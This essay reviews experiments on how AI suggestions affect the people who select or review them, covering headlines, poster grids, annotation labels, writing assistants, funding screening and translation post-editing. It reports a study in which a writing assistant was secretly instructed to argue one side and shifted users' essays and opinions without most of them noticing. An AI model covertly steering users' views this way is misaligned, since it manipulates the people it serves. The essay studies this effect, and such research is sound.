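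Like a circus manager, an editor who only picks among AI-generated headlines evaluates ideas without first looking for her own. On Berg's account, this makes her more likely to undervalue an unusual headline. But unlike the circus creators, she has no reason to overrate a headline out of pride, because she didn't write any of them.

### Picking one of three AI headlines

Ding and colleagues tested selection on a task very close to the library example. In July 2022, they recruited 40 people with experience in journalism, editing or writing, and had each produce headlines for the same 20 news articles. Ten people wrote the headlines themselves. Another ten picked one of three headlines written by text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time. A third group first chose from five keywords the model had extracted from the article, then picked one of three headlines it wrote based on their choice.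 The last group did the same but could also edit the headline they picked.

Twenty other people with headline experience judged the results. For each article, they ranked six headlines from best to worst: one from each group, the article's original headline, and a model-generated headline that no person had selected. The criteria were taste, attractiveness, clarity and truth. The times in the table exclude time spent reading the article.

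| Source of the headline | Mean rank (1 = best) | Times ranked first | Times ranked last | Time per headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | 3.8 | 56 | 98 | 112 s |
| Selecting | 3.7 | 56 | 75 | 32 s |
| Guiding, then selecting | 3.4 | 71 | 58 | 42 s |
| Guiding, selecting, then editing | 3.4 | 70 | 58 | 98 s |
| Original headline | 3.2 | 87 | 38 | – |
| AI alone | 3.2 | 70 | 37 | – |

People selected headlines much faster than they wrote them, but the selected headlines were not significantly better than the written ones, and were significantly worse than those the model produced with no human help. The people who only selected also spent longer reading the articles, and the four groups did not differ significantly in total time including reading.

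Picking one of three AI-generated headlines at random should give about the same quality as the AI working alone. But the headlines that experienced writers selected ranked half a place lower than the AI's alone, so the writers apparently chose worse than chance. Their taste may have differed from the evaluators', but the study's design also allows less surprising explanations.

Chance could explain the gap between the selecting group and the AI-only condition. The selecting group supplied 200 headlines, each of which received about two rankings. The AI-only condition had just 20 headlines, one per article, and all 20 evaluators ranked every one, so its roughly 400 rankings cover only 20 pieces of text. If half the variation in the rankings comes from the headlines and half from the evaluators' differing tastes, the gap is about two standard errors, which is borderline. It would be more than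 four if all the rankings were independent, as the published tests assume.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compares human and AI research ideas after researchers had carried them out. The significance of its results depends on whether the analysis treats each review or each idea as one data point. When it counts all 181 reviews separately, the human ideas score significantly higher for excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality. When it first averages the reviews of each of the 43 ideas, none of these differences is significant.

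The two conditions may also have started from different headlines. For the selecting group, the prompt asked for three high-quality headlines in one reply. The paper lists no separate prompt for the AI-only headlines. If they came from a request for a single headline, or were always the first of three, they may have been better than the average candidate that the selecting group saw, because a model's second and third headlines may be weaker than its first. The simplest way to check people's judgement would have been to have evaluators rank each chosen headline against the two that the same person rejected. Ding and colleagues did not do this, so their results cannot show whether the choices were good.

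Taste may still have played a part, because the writers and evaluators could have applied the same written criteria differently. Writers who could edit often toned headlines down. One changed "ruining the environment" to "contributing to climate change". If writers in the selecting group were equally cautious, they may have rejected headlines that the evaluators would have found more attractive. Writers in the selecting group also received the same $20 however well they chose, and spent only about half a minute on each headline.

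Small differences could move a headline a long way in the rankings. For a story about vaccination in the US Army National Guard, one evaluator ranked the AI-only headline "Army National Guard Faces Recruiting Crisis Amid Covid Vaccine Deadline" first. A nearly identical headline from the selecting group said "vaccination deadline" without mentioning Covid. The evaluator ranked it third and gave the missing word as the reason.

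Ding and colleagues conclude that AI headlines are good on average but that people are still needed to correct the model's errors. Their rankings do not support the second conclusion, because the AI-only headlines came last less often than those from any of the four groups of people, and the study did not count factual errors. Having a person check headlines against the story may well be useful, but showing this would require a test that includes wrong headlines, such as "Council saves Elm Street library", and records how often people choose them.

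Choosing a keyword first improved the results. This fits the earlier calculations, because a keyword changes what the model is likely to propose. Some keywords missed the point of the article, and participants complained about them. Editing the headlines afterwards more than doubled the time spent on each one but did not measurably improve their quality. People in the editing group changed an average of 8.5 of their 20 headlines, usually in minor ways.

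Newer evidence on whether human selection adds quality is scarce and mostly indirect. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports an experiment where students rated design proposals from GPT-3.5 and then revised their own designs. Students with more expertise and creative ability produced better revisions, but those who had judged the AI's proposals more accurately did not. This result is about revising designs, so accurate judges might still have picked the best proposal from a set.

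A 2022 result also can't show how much selection helps with current models. If nearly all the candidates are now competent, an editor has fewer bad ones to avoid, but those that remain may be harder to spot because they are just as well written. Selection would then add less to average quality than it once could, though it might still matter a great deal for catching the occasional well-written headline that is wrong.

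### Do people choose the middle option?

Image generators often show several pictures in a grid. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, argue that this arrangement draws people towards the pictures in the middle of the range. If they are right, a tool that offers more varied pictures could lead people to choose more conventional ones.

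Researchers made posters on eight themes and arranged those for each theme on a scale from −3 (most minimal) to +3 (busiest). Three raters confirmed the order. Fifty people aged 18 to 35 then saw the posters in grids of eight, placed at random. Each varied set had two posters at 0 and one at each of the other six points on the scale. Each similar set had four posters at 0, two at −1 and two at +1. For every set, participants picked the poster they liked most. In a separate task, they picked the one that best represented the set's style.

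Chen and Jiao counted how often people chose either of two central posters that appeared in both kinds of set. Someone choosing at random would pick one of them 25% of the time. When people picked the poster they liked most, they chose one of these two in 56% of the varied sets and 34% of the similar ones. When they picked the most representative poster, the figures were 66% and 38%.

The comparison between 56% and 34% is seriously flawed because the similar sets contained four posters at the central position, but only two of them counted. Someone who always picked a central poster, with no favourite among the four, would score 100% in the varied sets and 50% in the similar ones. If participants liked all four equally, central posters received 68% of choices in the similar sets, twice the 34% counted, compared with 56% in the varied sets.

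A central poster had four central or near-central rivals fewer in the varied sets, however, so 68% and 56% are not directly comparable either. A fairer check is to ask whether the set needs to have any influence at all. Suppose every poster has a fixed appeal that depends only on its position: 100 at the centre, 47 one step away, 21 two steps away and 11 three steps away. Suppose also that people choose each poster in proportion to its appeal. The two counted posters would then receive

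$$\frac{200}{4\times100+4\times47}=34\%\ \text{in similar sets},\qquad \frac{200}{2\times(100+47+21+11)}=56\%\ \text{in varied sets}$$

These percentages exactly match the ones Chen and Jiao observed, and the calculation assumes that how much someone likes a poster doesn't depend on the others in the grid. I chose the four values to fit, so the match doesn't prove that people choose this way. But it does mean the results aren't evidence that variety itself pushed people towards the centre.

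Even if the preference for the centre was fixed, the simplest explanation is that the central posters were better. The scale ran from sparse to crowded, and many people dislike both extremes. A poster's position on the scale was also its level of visual complexity, so the experiment cannot show whether participants preferred the middle of a set or moderately busy posters. They gave similar reasons for central and non-central choices, and "more attractive" was the most common for both. Chen and Jiao see this as a sign of an unconscious bias, but people who simply found the central posters more attractive would have answered the same way.

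Chen and Jiao also used handmade posters, which let them control how much the posters varied. Image generators produce pictures that differ in quality as well as style, and a malformed hand or a misspelt title could easily outweigh any effect of the grid.

The results also do not show that varied sets lead to less varied choices. Choices from a similar set could be at most two steps apart on the scale. In the varied sets, 44% of choices went to posters away from the centre, some of them up to six steps apart. In the similar sets, the figure was only 32%, assuming the four central posters were equally popular. A company that wants varied posters would probably still do better to offer its designers varied sets.

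### Averaging, compromise and avoiding extremes

Chen and Jiao favour an explanation based on ensemble perception, the ability to take in the average of a group of objects, such as the sizes of circles or the expressions on faces, without examining each one. People might then lean towards whatever resembles the average. Chen and Jiao acknowledge two rival explanations from research on decisions. In the *compromise effect*, an option becomes more popular when it falls between the alternatives. *Extremeness aversion* is a tendency to avoid the options at either end.

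Suppose the library editor sees "Council defers library decision", "Elm Street library wins reprieve" and "Elm Street library SAVED!", and picks the second. She may have picked it because it is closest to her overall impression of the three, or because it seems a safe compromise between dull and excitable. She may have ruled out the first as too dull and the third as too excitable. The second may also be the best headline. With three options, all these explanations predict the same choice.

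An experiment could test whether people choose a poster for its fixed appeal or for its position in the middle of the set. It would use seven posters, numbered from 0 (the plainest) to 6 (the busiest). One group would see posters 0 to 4 and another would see posters 2 to 6, so poster 2 would be in the middle for the first group and poster 4 for the second. If each poster's appeal is fixed, the ratio of choices between posters 2 and 4 should be the same in both groups. If people favour the middle, that ratio should shift towards poster 2 in the first group and poster 4 in the second.

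To test whether people favour the average, the researchers could show all seven posters and then add several extra plain ones, which would make the average plainer without changing the two ends. If people favour the average, poster 2 should gain on poster 4. If they compromise between the ends, they should still favour poster 3. If they show only extremeness aversion, posters 0 and 6 should do badly, but poster 3 should have no special advantage over its neighbours. Comparing only posters that appear in both versions would avoid the counting problem in the original study.

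The answer would affect how designers lay out these tools. Chen and Jiao suggest showing pictures in small groups, one after another, so that people cannot average the whole set at a glance. That might help if averaging leads people to choose the central picture. It would do little if they remember the earlier pictures and still want a compromise, and nothing if they choose the central picture because it is the best.

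## Does seeing the AI's answer first change the reviewer's judgement?

Some systems show a person a single proposed answer and ask her to approve or correct it. Suppose the newspaper tags every story by subject, and when the editor opens the library story, the system has already filled in "community victory". She can delete the tag, but she can no longer find out which tag she would have chosen if the field had been blank.

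In experiments on labelling, opinion writing and screening funding applications, people who saw the AI's answer before finishing their own moved towards it. It is harder to show that their answers got worse, because most of these tasks have no agreed right answer.

### Reviewing suggested labels

Social scientists often pay several people to label the same text and keep the labels that most of them choose. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested what happens when those people see a model's labels first. The text was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19. Community workers had written 20 labels for these conversations, such as "Family & Friends" for relatives or friends who influenced a speaker's health decisions. Five annotators labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Across all versions of the experiment,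 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations.

One group worked without help. Three others saw GPT-4's labels, each in a different format: a list of "suggested tags" below the quote, the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, or answers already highlighted on the form. Another group saw a list from Meta's Llama 3.1. The table shows what share of the suggested labels the annotators also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree. The "no suggestions" column shows how often unaided annotators happened to choose GPT-4's labels.

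| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions (range over three formats) | Llama's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The three ways of showing GPT-4's labels had similar effects on the majority vote, so a note saying the labels came from AI did little to deter people from choosing them. Unanimous agreement was most common when the labels were already highlighted on the form.

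A majority vote makes the change look larger than it is for a single annotator. If every annotator had the same independent chance of choosing a suggested label, and that chance rose from 45% to 70%, the share of suggested labels with at least three of five votes would rise from 41% to 84%. This is only a rough guide, because some labels are more obvious than others, but it shows that a moderate influence on each person can double the group's agreement with the AI.

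Annotators spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quote with GPT-4's labels and 54 seconds without them, although Schroeder and colleagues had expected the suggestions to save time. Part of the increase may come from an extra question that the assisted groups answered about how helpful the suggestions were, so the experiment doesn't show that suggestions slow people down. But there was no sign of the large time saving that people often expect from reviewing AI output.

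Annotators who saw suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but their scores on test questions did not improve significantly. Nearly everyone in an earlier trial had agreed on the answers to these questions, so they were easy and could detect inattention but not subtler misunderstandings.

Without GPT-4's suggestions, annotators assigned "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of the three personal motives for health decisions. When annotators saw GPT-4's list, the count rose to 19, equal to the count for the wish to get back to normal. A health department could plan quite different campaigns from those two results.

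### Marking a model against its own suggestions

Researchers also use human labels to measure how good a model is. A common score is F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds. Here "correct" means that the label is in a reference set, usually made by people:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{labels in both sets}}{\text{labels from the model}+\text{labels in the reference set}}$$

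Suppose the newspaper wants to know which of 100 letters about the library mention its cost. Unaided readers pick 20 letters and the model picks 20, but only 8 letters are on both lists. The model's F1 is 16 / 40 = 0.4.

Now suppose the readers see the model's list before they decide. They accept 6 of the 12 letters they would otherwise have left out, and they overlook 6 of the 12 that the model missed. Their list still has 20 letters, but 14 of them are also on the model's list, so F1 rises to 28 / 40 = 0.7 even though the model has not improved. If the readers had accepted the model's whole list and added nothing, F1 would have been 1 regardless of the list's quality.

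The same thing happened on a large scale in the New York data. GPT-4's output had an average F1 of 0.47 when compared with the labels of unaided annotators. The same output scored 0.79 when compared with the labels of annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the annotators had seen Llama's suggestions. The largest increase was for "Health Education & Support", where GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4's F1 did not change for quotes about life after the pandemic, where it and the unaided annotators already agreed well.

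Some of the increase could come from annotators recognising correct labels on the list that they would otherwise have overlooked, which would make the reviewed labels better than the unaided ones. But at least one suggestion was doubtful. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of a speaker who praises a place called Phipps for its children's activities and adds, "You come, you get jobs". GPT-4 suggested the label "Employers", but the instructions reserve it for workplaces that influenced a health decision, and the speaker mentions no such decision.

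Without suggestions, a majority of annotators applied the label "Employers" to 8 quotes, while GPT-4 applied it to 24. The F1 between them was 0.50, so GPT-4 found all 8 and added 16 more. With suggestions, the F1 for this label was 0.91, so the annotators must have accepted most of the extra 16. If many of those resembled the Phipps quote, the review lowered the quality of the data and inflated GPT-4's score.

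Using a second model as the reference would not solve the problem. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (an F1 of 0.62) than either did with unaided people. If reviewers moved their labels towards GPT-4's, Llama's score would probably rise too, even if nobody had seen Llama's output. An independent test needs annotators who have seen neither model's labels.

### Suggestions that argue for one side

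Unlike a label, a suggested sentence can contain an argument. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. The participants were writing rather than reviewing, but those with AI help had to judge AI-generated phrases as they wrote.

About a third of the participants wrote without help. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused. The researchers had instructed the assistant, without telling the writers, to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

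People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally strong effect in the other direction. Yet only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the AI, and participants wrote 63% without accepting any of its words.

In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effects on these answers were small (0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one), but they suggest that the assistants influenced people's opinions as well as what they wrote.

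Haste may explain part of the effect on the writing. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to +1 (good), the assistants shifted posts by 0.38 points among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. People chose their own pace, so the difference could also reflect how much they cared about the question. The assistants clearly affected the slower writers too.

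Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with their assistant and 30% of those who disagreed with it said its suggestions were unbalanced. Between 20% and 34% thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

The researchers asked participants only after the writing task what they had believed before it, because stating an opinion beforehand might have committed them to it. Even these recollections differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on which assistant people had used. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions about the same, so some people probably misremembered theirs. An editor who is sure she would have chosen "community victory" anyway may be making the same mistake.

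The experiment covered one topic, and the survey followed soon after the writing. The assistants were also much more one-sided than an ordinary writing tool, since 86% of their complete sentences took the intended side. The results show that suggestions can change opinions, but not how much a typical assistant changes them.

### Answering a suggestion instead of a question

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this influence works in *Reactive Writers*. They had 19 people write on the same question with one of the slanted assistants, then interviewed them while replaying their sessions. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so their figures help explain the earlier result but do not independently confirm it.

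In the interviews, people said they started with an idea of their own, and a suggestion appeared when they paused to phrase it. They then stopped asking themselves what they thought and asked whether they agreed with the suggestion. If it seemed acceptable, they often kept it and added an example from their own lives. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing".

Writers could agree with every suggestion they accepted and still end up with a different argument from the one they had planned. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Each point was reasonable, but together they reversed the emphasis of the piece. The library editor could accept three true sentences about delighted residents in the same way and never discuss the budget.

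Participants still felt in control because they could delete anything. Two said they had started accepting suggestions without reading them to the end after earlier ones had seemed sound. Others rejected suggestions but then wrote rebuttals to them, so the assistant still influenced what they wrote about.

In the sessions, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering it in their post, and 1.65 times the odds of covering it in words they had typed themselves. These figures overstate the assistant's influence because its suggestions continued whatever the writer had begun. Someone who starts a sentence about addiction is likely to get a suggestion about addiction, and would have covered the topic anyway.

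Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, while those with the favourable assistant wrote more about worldwide connections. The writers' own interests can't explain this difference, although part of it comes directly from the assistant's text that they accepted.

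The sessions also help explain why suggestions save so little time. On average, people took 31% of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Sessions lasted just over four minutes, and for nearly two of those minutes suggestions were on screen and people were not typing.

Another way to separate influence from coincidence is to give everyone the same fixed suggestion. Welzel and Vincent (2026) did this in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*. They had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and complete an analytical task and a creative one, with an AI suggestion for only one of the two. They then compared every answer with the suggestion for that task, whether or not the writer had seen it. Any two answers about the same story will have something in common, and the answers written without the suggestion show how much.

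Answers from people who had seen the suggestion shared 10.8% of their vocabulary with it, compared with 9.3% for unaided answers. Their sentence structure and tone were also closer to the suggestion. Similarity in meaning rose from 0.642 to 0.676, but the increase was not statistically significant. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest effect on meaning. It also tested several measures without correcting for the number of tests, so the significant results are tentative too.

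Most of the change came from the analytical task, where the suggestion was a complete answer. In the creative task, the suggestion was an outline, and only the tone of people's answers moved significantly closer to it. Welzel and Vincent see this as a reason to offer outlines. But they didn't test an outline for the analytical task or a complete answer for the creative one, so the kind of task could explain the difference just as well.

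Afterwards, 28 of the 47 said they would have answered differently without the suggestion. More of them mentioned different ideas (15) than different wording (11), but measured similarity rose most clearly for wording, structure and tone. Either the measure of meaning missed borrowed ideas, or people misjudged how the suggestion had affected them.

### Screening applications with an AI recommendation

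Reviewers often have to reject things as well as label or describe them. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied this with MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social enterprises. The study used 48 real applications to the programme's 2024 health equity competition. The screeners were 72 staff, judges and others connected with MIT Solve, and 156 students and recent graduates from outside it. They had to decide whether each application should go forward, with a two-and-a-half-minute timer for each one.

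Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI help, a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the application, or a recommendation with written reasons. Three of MIT Solve's five criteria are mostly factual, such as whether a prototype exists. The other two require judgement about questions such as whether an application is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The table shows how often screeners passed an application.

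| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI help | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on a criterion that needs judgement | 76% | 56% | 45% |

GPT-4's recommendations influenced screeners in both directions, most strongly where people working alone had disagreed with it most. Without help, screeners passed about three-quarters of the applications that GPT-4 would have failed on grounds of judgement, but they passed fewer than half when they saw its reasons. Recommendations to fail an application influenced screeners with expertise about as much as the others.

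The written reasons made no significant difference for factual criteria, but they increased agreement with GPT-4 on criteria that required judgement. A screener can look in the application to check a claim that there is no prototype, but she has no comparable way to check a claim that a proposal lacks depth, so a fluent paragraph may persuade her. Welzel and Vincent describe earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues that is consistent with this. In that work, explanations reduced overreliance only when they made the AI's answer easier or more worthwhile to check.

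Lane and colleagues explain that GPT-4 generates both its verdict and its reasons by predicting text. The reasons are not a record of how it reached the verdict, so a convincing reason is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

Outside judges also rated the applications, which gives some indication of quality. Screeners who saw only the recommendation selected better-rated applications than those who had no AI help or who also saw reasons. The group that saw reasons agreed with GPT-4 more and was the strictest, passing 57% of applications compared with 62% for the recommendation-only group. Stricter screening should normally leave a better selection, which makes this group's apparently worse choices even more surprising. However, this was a supplementary analysis of only 48 applications.

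GPT-4 scored each application on every criterion, and the researchers set the pass mark at 75% because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. As a result, GPT-4 recommended passing only 42% of applications, while people working alone passed 68%. With a lower pass mark, the same model could have made screeners more lenient, so whoever sets the mark influences the decisions of people who believe they are applying their own standards.

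MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes the tool that staff later used, which estimates each application's chance of passing and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff who open an application marked "Fail" are in much the same position as the screeners who saw a recommendation without reasons.

### When following the AI is reasonable

A reviewer who changes her answer after seeing a better one has learned from it, so movement towards the AI's answer is not in itself evidence of automation bias. GPT-4 may apply a list of 20 labels more consistently than a person who has just read the instructions, and MIT Solve's screeners seem to have made better choices with a bare recommendation than without one.

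The important question is whether people can tell good suggestions from bad ones. Suppose reviewers check the tags on 100 stories, and the AI's tag is right for 80 of them. In this invented example, both groups with AI help do better than people working alone:

| Share of correct answers | Working alone | Careful reviewers | Deferential reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's tag is right (80 stories) | 70% | 90% | 95% |
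| AI's tag is wrong (20 stories) | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| All stories | 70% | 86% | 82% |

The overall scores of 86% and 82% are similar. Only the 20 stories with wrong tags show that deferential reviewers abandoned their own correct judgements. To measure this, researchers can plant suggestions they know are wrong. The errors have to be plausible and about as rare as in real work, because people who keep seeing obvious mistakes will become more suspicious.

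Researchers can also record each person's answer before showing the AI's, then count how many people change their own. Some people change their answers on a second look anyway, so the experiment needs a comparison group that answers twice without advice. Answering first may make people more resistant to the advice, which complicates the measurement but could be a useful safeguard.

None of the experiments described here combined planted errors with a first answer. Welzel and Vincent checked their suggestions for accuracy beforehand, so nobody in their study could accept a false one. These experiments provide good evidence that suggestions influence people, but much less evidence of how often that influence leads to mistakes.

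### Why advice can help each reviewer and harm the panel

When answers are numbers, recording a reviewer's first answer also lets researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is 0 if she ignores the AI, 0.5 if she moves halfway to its answer and 1 if she adopts it. They can't calculate it if her first answer equals the AI's, and it is unreliable if the two are very close.

The best weight depends on how many reviewers there are. Suppose each reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and are independent of everyone else's, with no tendency to score too high or too low. The AI's score for this application is wrong by 8 points, and everyone sees the same score. If *n* reviewers each give it a weight of *w*, the mean squared error of their average is

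$$\text{MSE}=(1-w)^2\,\frac{10^2}{n}+w^2\times 8^2$$

For a single reviewer with a weight of 0.5, the error is 25 + 16 = 41, compared with 100 if she ignores the AI, so she has good reason to use its answer. For ten reviewers, the error without AI is only 10, because their independent mistakes largely cancel. With a weight of 0.5, it rises to 2.5 + 16 = 18.5. The reviewers' part of the error shrinks as the panel grows, but the AI's part stays at 16 because all the reviewers have moved towards the same wrong score.

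| Reviewers | Error without AI | Error if each gives the AI a weight of 0.5 | Best weight | Error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 41 | 0.61 | 39 |
| 2 | 50 | 28.5 | 0.44 | 28.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 21 | 0.24 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 18.5 | 0.14 | 8.6 |

Each of the ten reviewers gives the AI's score half the weight. This is reasonable and, if anything, slightly too sceptical, because a reviewer working alone should give it a weight of 0.61. But in this example the AI's score is worth only about as much as the scores of one and a half reviewers. When all ten reviewers give it half the weight, it counts for as much as their own ten scores combined.

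The panel would also look more reliable. The standard deviation of the scores falls from 10 to 5 because everyone has moved halfway towards the same number. Someone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would trust the panel more, even though its error had nearly doubled. The rise in unanimous labels in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues could be misread in the same way.

The calculation depends heavily on the reviewers' errors being independent. Reviewers who all trained in the same newsroom may share some mistakes. Suppose half of each person's error variance is common to everyone. Without AI, the average of ten reviewers then has an error of 55, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared half. If each reviewer gives the AI a weight of 0.5, and the AI's error is unrelated to theirs, the panel's error falls to about 30.

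MIT Solve normally has two people screen each application separately and discuss it only if they disagree. In the original example, two reviewers do better with the AI's score than without it, and a weight of 0.5 is close to the best choice. A newspaper that asks ten editors to forecast a story's readership could lose more if all ten see the AI's forecast first.

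## What happens in professional translation, advertising and news work?

Professional translators were correcting machine drafts, a task called post-editing, long before newspapers tried AI-generated headlines. Because the source text fixes most of the content, two translations of the same sentence differ mainly in wording, tone and emphasis. Researchers can therefore see quite precisely how a machine draft affects a translator's choices.

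For years, researchers mostly judged post-editing, in which translators correct machine drafts, by counting errors, and by that measure it did well. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, reviews studies in which post-edited texts were about as accurate as translations from scratch, or more accurate. He also cites an experiment by Daems and colleagues in which neither translation students nor a classifier using 55 linguistic features could distinguish post-edited news articles from those translated from scratch.

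### What a machine draft leaves behind

To find differences that an error count would miss, Toral compared post-edited translations with translations from scratch in three collections of news and subtitles, which gave him six comparisons across five language directions. One measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. In every comparison, the ratio was 1.2% to 4.8% lower in the post-edited texts than in those translated from scratch, and lower still in the raw machine output. Toral's explanation is that translation systems tend to produce the renderings that were most common in their training data, and post-editors restore only some of the lost variety.

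He also looked for interference, meaning traces of the source language in the translation. One of his measures is the difference in length between source and translation, divided by the length of the source. A low score suggests that the translator stayed close to the form of the original. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, checked their own measures of literalness on two French translations of "It is raining cats and dogs outside." The word-for-word version is "Il pleut des chats et des chiens dehors." The idiomatic version, which means "it is raining ropes outside", is "Il pleut des cordes dehors." The English sentence has 36 characters, the literal version 40 and the idiomatic one 27, so on Toral's measure the literal version scores 4/36 = 0.11 and the idiomatic one 9/36 = 0.25.

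Any competent post-editor would correct a literal French translation of "raining cats and dogs". A sentence that follows the English closely but contains no errors is harder to deal with. In five of Toral's six comparisons, post-edited sentences were closer in length to the source than sentences translated from scratch. In all six, their grammatical patterns were also closer to those of the source language.

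Some of these differences have other causes. In the subtitle collection, professionals did the post-editing, but volunteers translated from scratch. In one of the news collections, the translators who worked from scratch used a Czech original, while the post-editors received machine translations of its German, English or Spanish version. That collection had the largest differences in length and grammar. Post-editors in both collections were also told to edit lightly, so if a text stayed close to the machine translation, that was partly because the client had asked for it.

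The third collection, of Chinese news translated into English, avoids these problems. Professionals produced both versions from original Chinese texts, and the post-editors had instructions to edit fully. The type-token ratio was still 4.8% lower in the post-edited version, the largest drop of the six. The length measure was 9.9% lower and the grammar measure 3.3% lower. These effects are small, and a less varied vocabulary isn't always a fault. Toral notes that technical translation needs consistency. A manual, for example, should use the same name for a valve throughout.

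His figures describe variety within each text, and he left the overlap between different people's post-edits for future research. That overlap could be much larger than a 5% change in vocabulary suggests. Suppose a word has three good translations, and translators working alone choose them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Two translators will then agree on the word 38% of the time. If everyone instead receives a machine draft with the most common choice, and half leave it while the others choose as before, the shares become 75%, 15% and 10%. Two translators now agree 60% of the time, although no single translation looks poorer.

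### Creativity in literary translation

Fiction is a harder test than news because readers value it largely for its style. For *Creativity in translation* (2022), Guerberof-Arenas and Toral had professionals translate a science-fiction story by Kurt Vonnegut into Catalan and Dutch. In each language, one translator worked from scratch on the first half of the story and edited a machine translation of the second, and another did the reverse. Both translators therefore contributed to the from-scratch version and the edited version, so a difference in their skill is unlikely to explain the result. The machine translations came from systems trained on novels. Five other literary translators, three for Catalan and two for Dutch, reviewed the texts without knowing how they had been produced.

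Two researchers had marked 185 places in the story that call for some ingenuity, such as metaphors, puns, slang and cultural references. Reviewers recorded whether the translation made a "creative shift" at each place by departing from the literal wording. They also gave penalty points for errors (1 for a minor one, 5 for a major one and 15 for a critical one) and could praise unusually good solutions. With 2,548 words in the story, the score is

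$$\text{creativity}=100\left(\frac{\text{creative shifts}}{185}-\frac{\text{error points}-\text{praise}}{2548}\right)$$

| Version | Creative shifts | Error points | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan, from scratch | 82 | 31 | 43 |
| Catalan, post-edited | 65 | 66 | 33 |
| Catalan, machine alone | 15 | 416 | −8 |
| Dutch, from scratch | 79 | 75 | 41 |
| Dutch, post-edited | 63 | 221 | 25 |
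| Dutch, machine alone | 26 | 528 | −7 |

The post-editors corrected most of the machine's errors and added dozens of creative shifts, but their translations still had many more errors and far fewer creative shifts than those they produced unaided. In Catalan, having fewer shifts accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the drop in creativity score, and errors for only about a tenth. In Dutch, errors account for a little over two-fifths.

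One sentence shows how this can happen. An expectant father asks, "What man in my shoes wouldn't be happy?" The machine translated this into Catalan as "Quin home de les meves sabates no estaria content?", which refers to a man "of my shoes". The post-editor replaced the idiom and wrote "Qui estaria content al meu lloc?", or "Who would be happy in my place?" This is natural Catalan, but it omits the "not", so the question implies the opposite. A person translating from scratch could make the same mistake, but to a post-editor, the sentence looks finished once the obvious error in the idiom is fixed.

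All three Catalan reviewers restored the missing negative, but only one marked its omission as a major error. All three credited the new idiom as a creative shift. Under the formula, a creative shift adds 0.54 points and a major error takes off 0.20, so a translator who improves an idiom but reverses the meaning still gains 0.34 points. These weights affect the size of the gap between the versions but not their ranking, because the post-edited texts had both fewer creative shifts and more errors.

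The sample is also very small. Reviewers agreed on which version was best, but often disagreed about whether a particular sentence contained an error. Neither Dutch translator had post-edited before, and one disliked using machine translation because he thought its suggestions were poor. *The Impact of Post-editing and Machine Translation on Creativity and Reading Experience* (2021), an earlier experiment with a different story, also by Guerberof-Arenas and Toral, found the same ranking, but only one reviewer judged creativity.

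In that earlier experiment, 88 Catalan speakers each read one of three versions of the story and answered questions about it. The version translated from scratch ranked highest for narrative engagement, but its readers' answers did not differ significantly from those of the post-edited version's readers. Professional reviewers may therefore see a loss that most readers don't notice, or the loss may be too small to detect with 88 readers split among three versions.

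### What the translators said

In interviews, the translators described the machine's proposals as a constraint. One compared them to a corset, and others said the text had primed them. They found it hard to get away from a proposal even when they changed it, and they sometimes accepted a sentence because it was acceptable, although they would never have written it. Several also lost the story's overall rhythm because they were repairing it one piece at a time. The drafts anchored these translators even though they were experienced professionals who all clearly preferred translating to post-editing and were free to depart from the drafts.

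The Catalan post-editors changed the machine's text a great deal, making about 55 edits per 100 words. Their translations from scratch differed from the machine's version by about 62 edits per 100 words, so by that measure the post-edited story was almost as far from the draft as an independent translation. A publisher who judged independent thought by the amount of editing would have seen no cause for concern.

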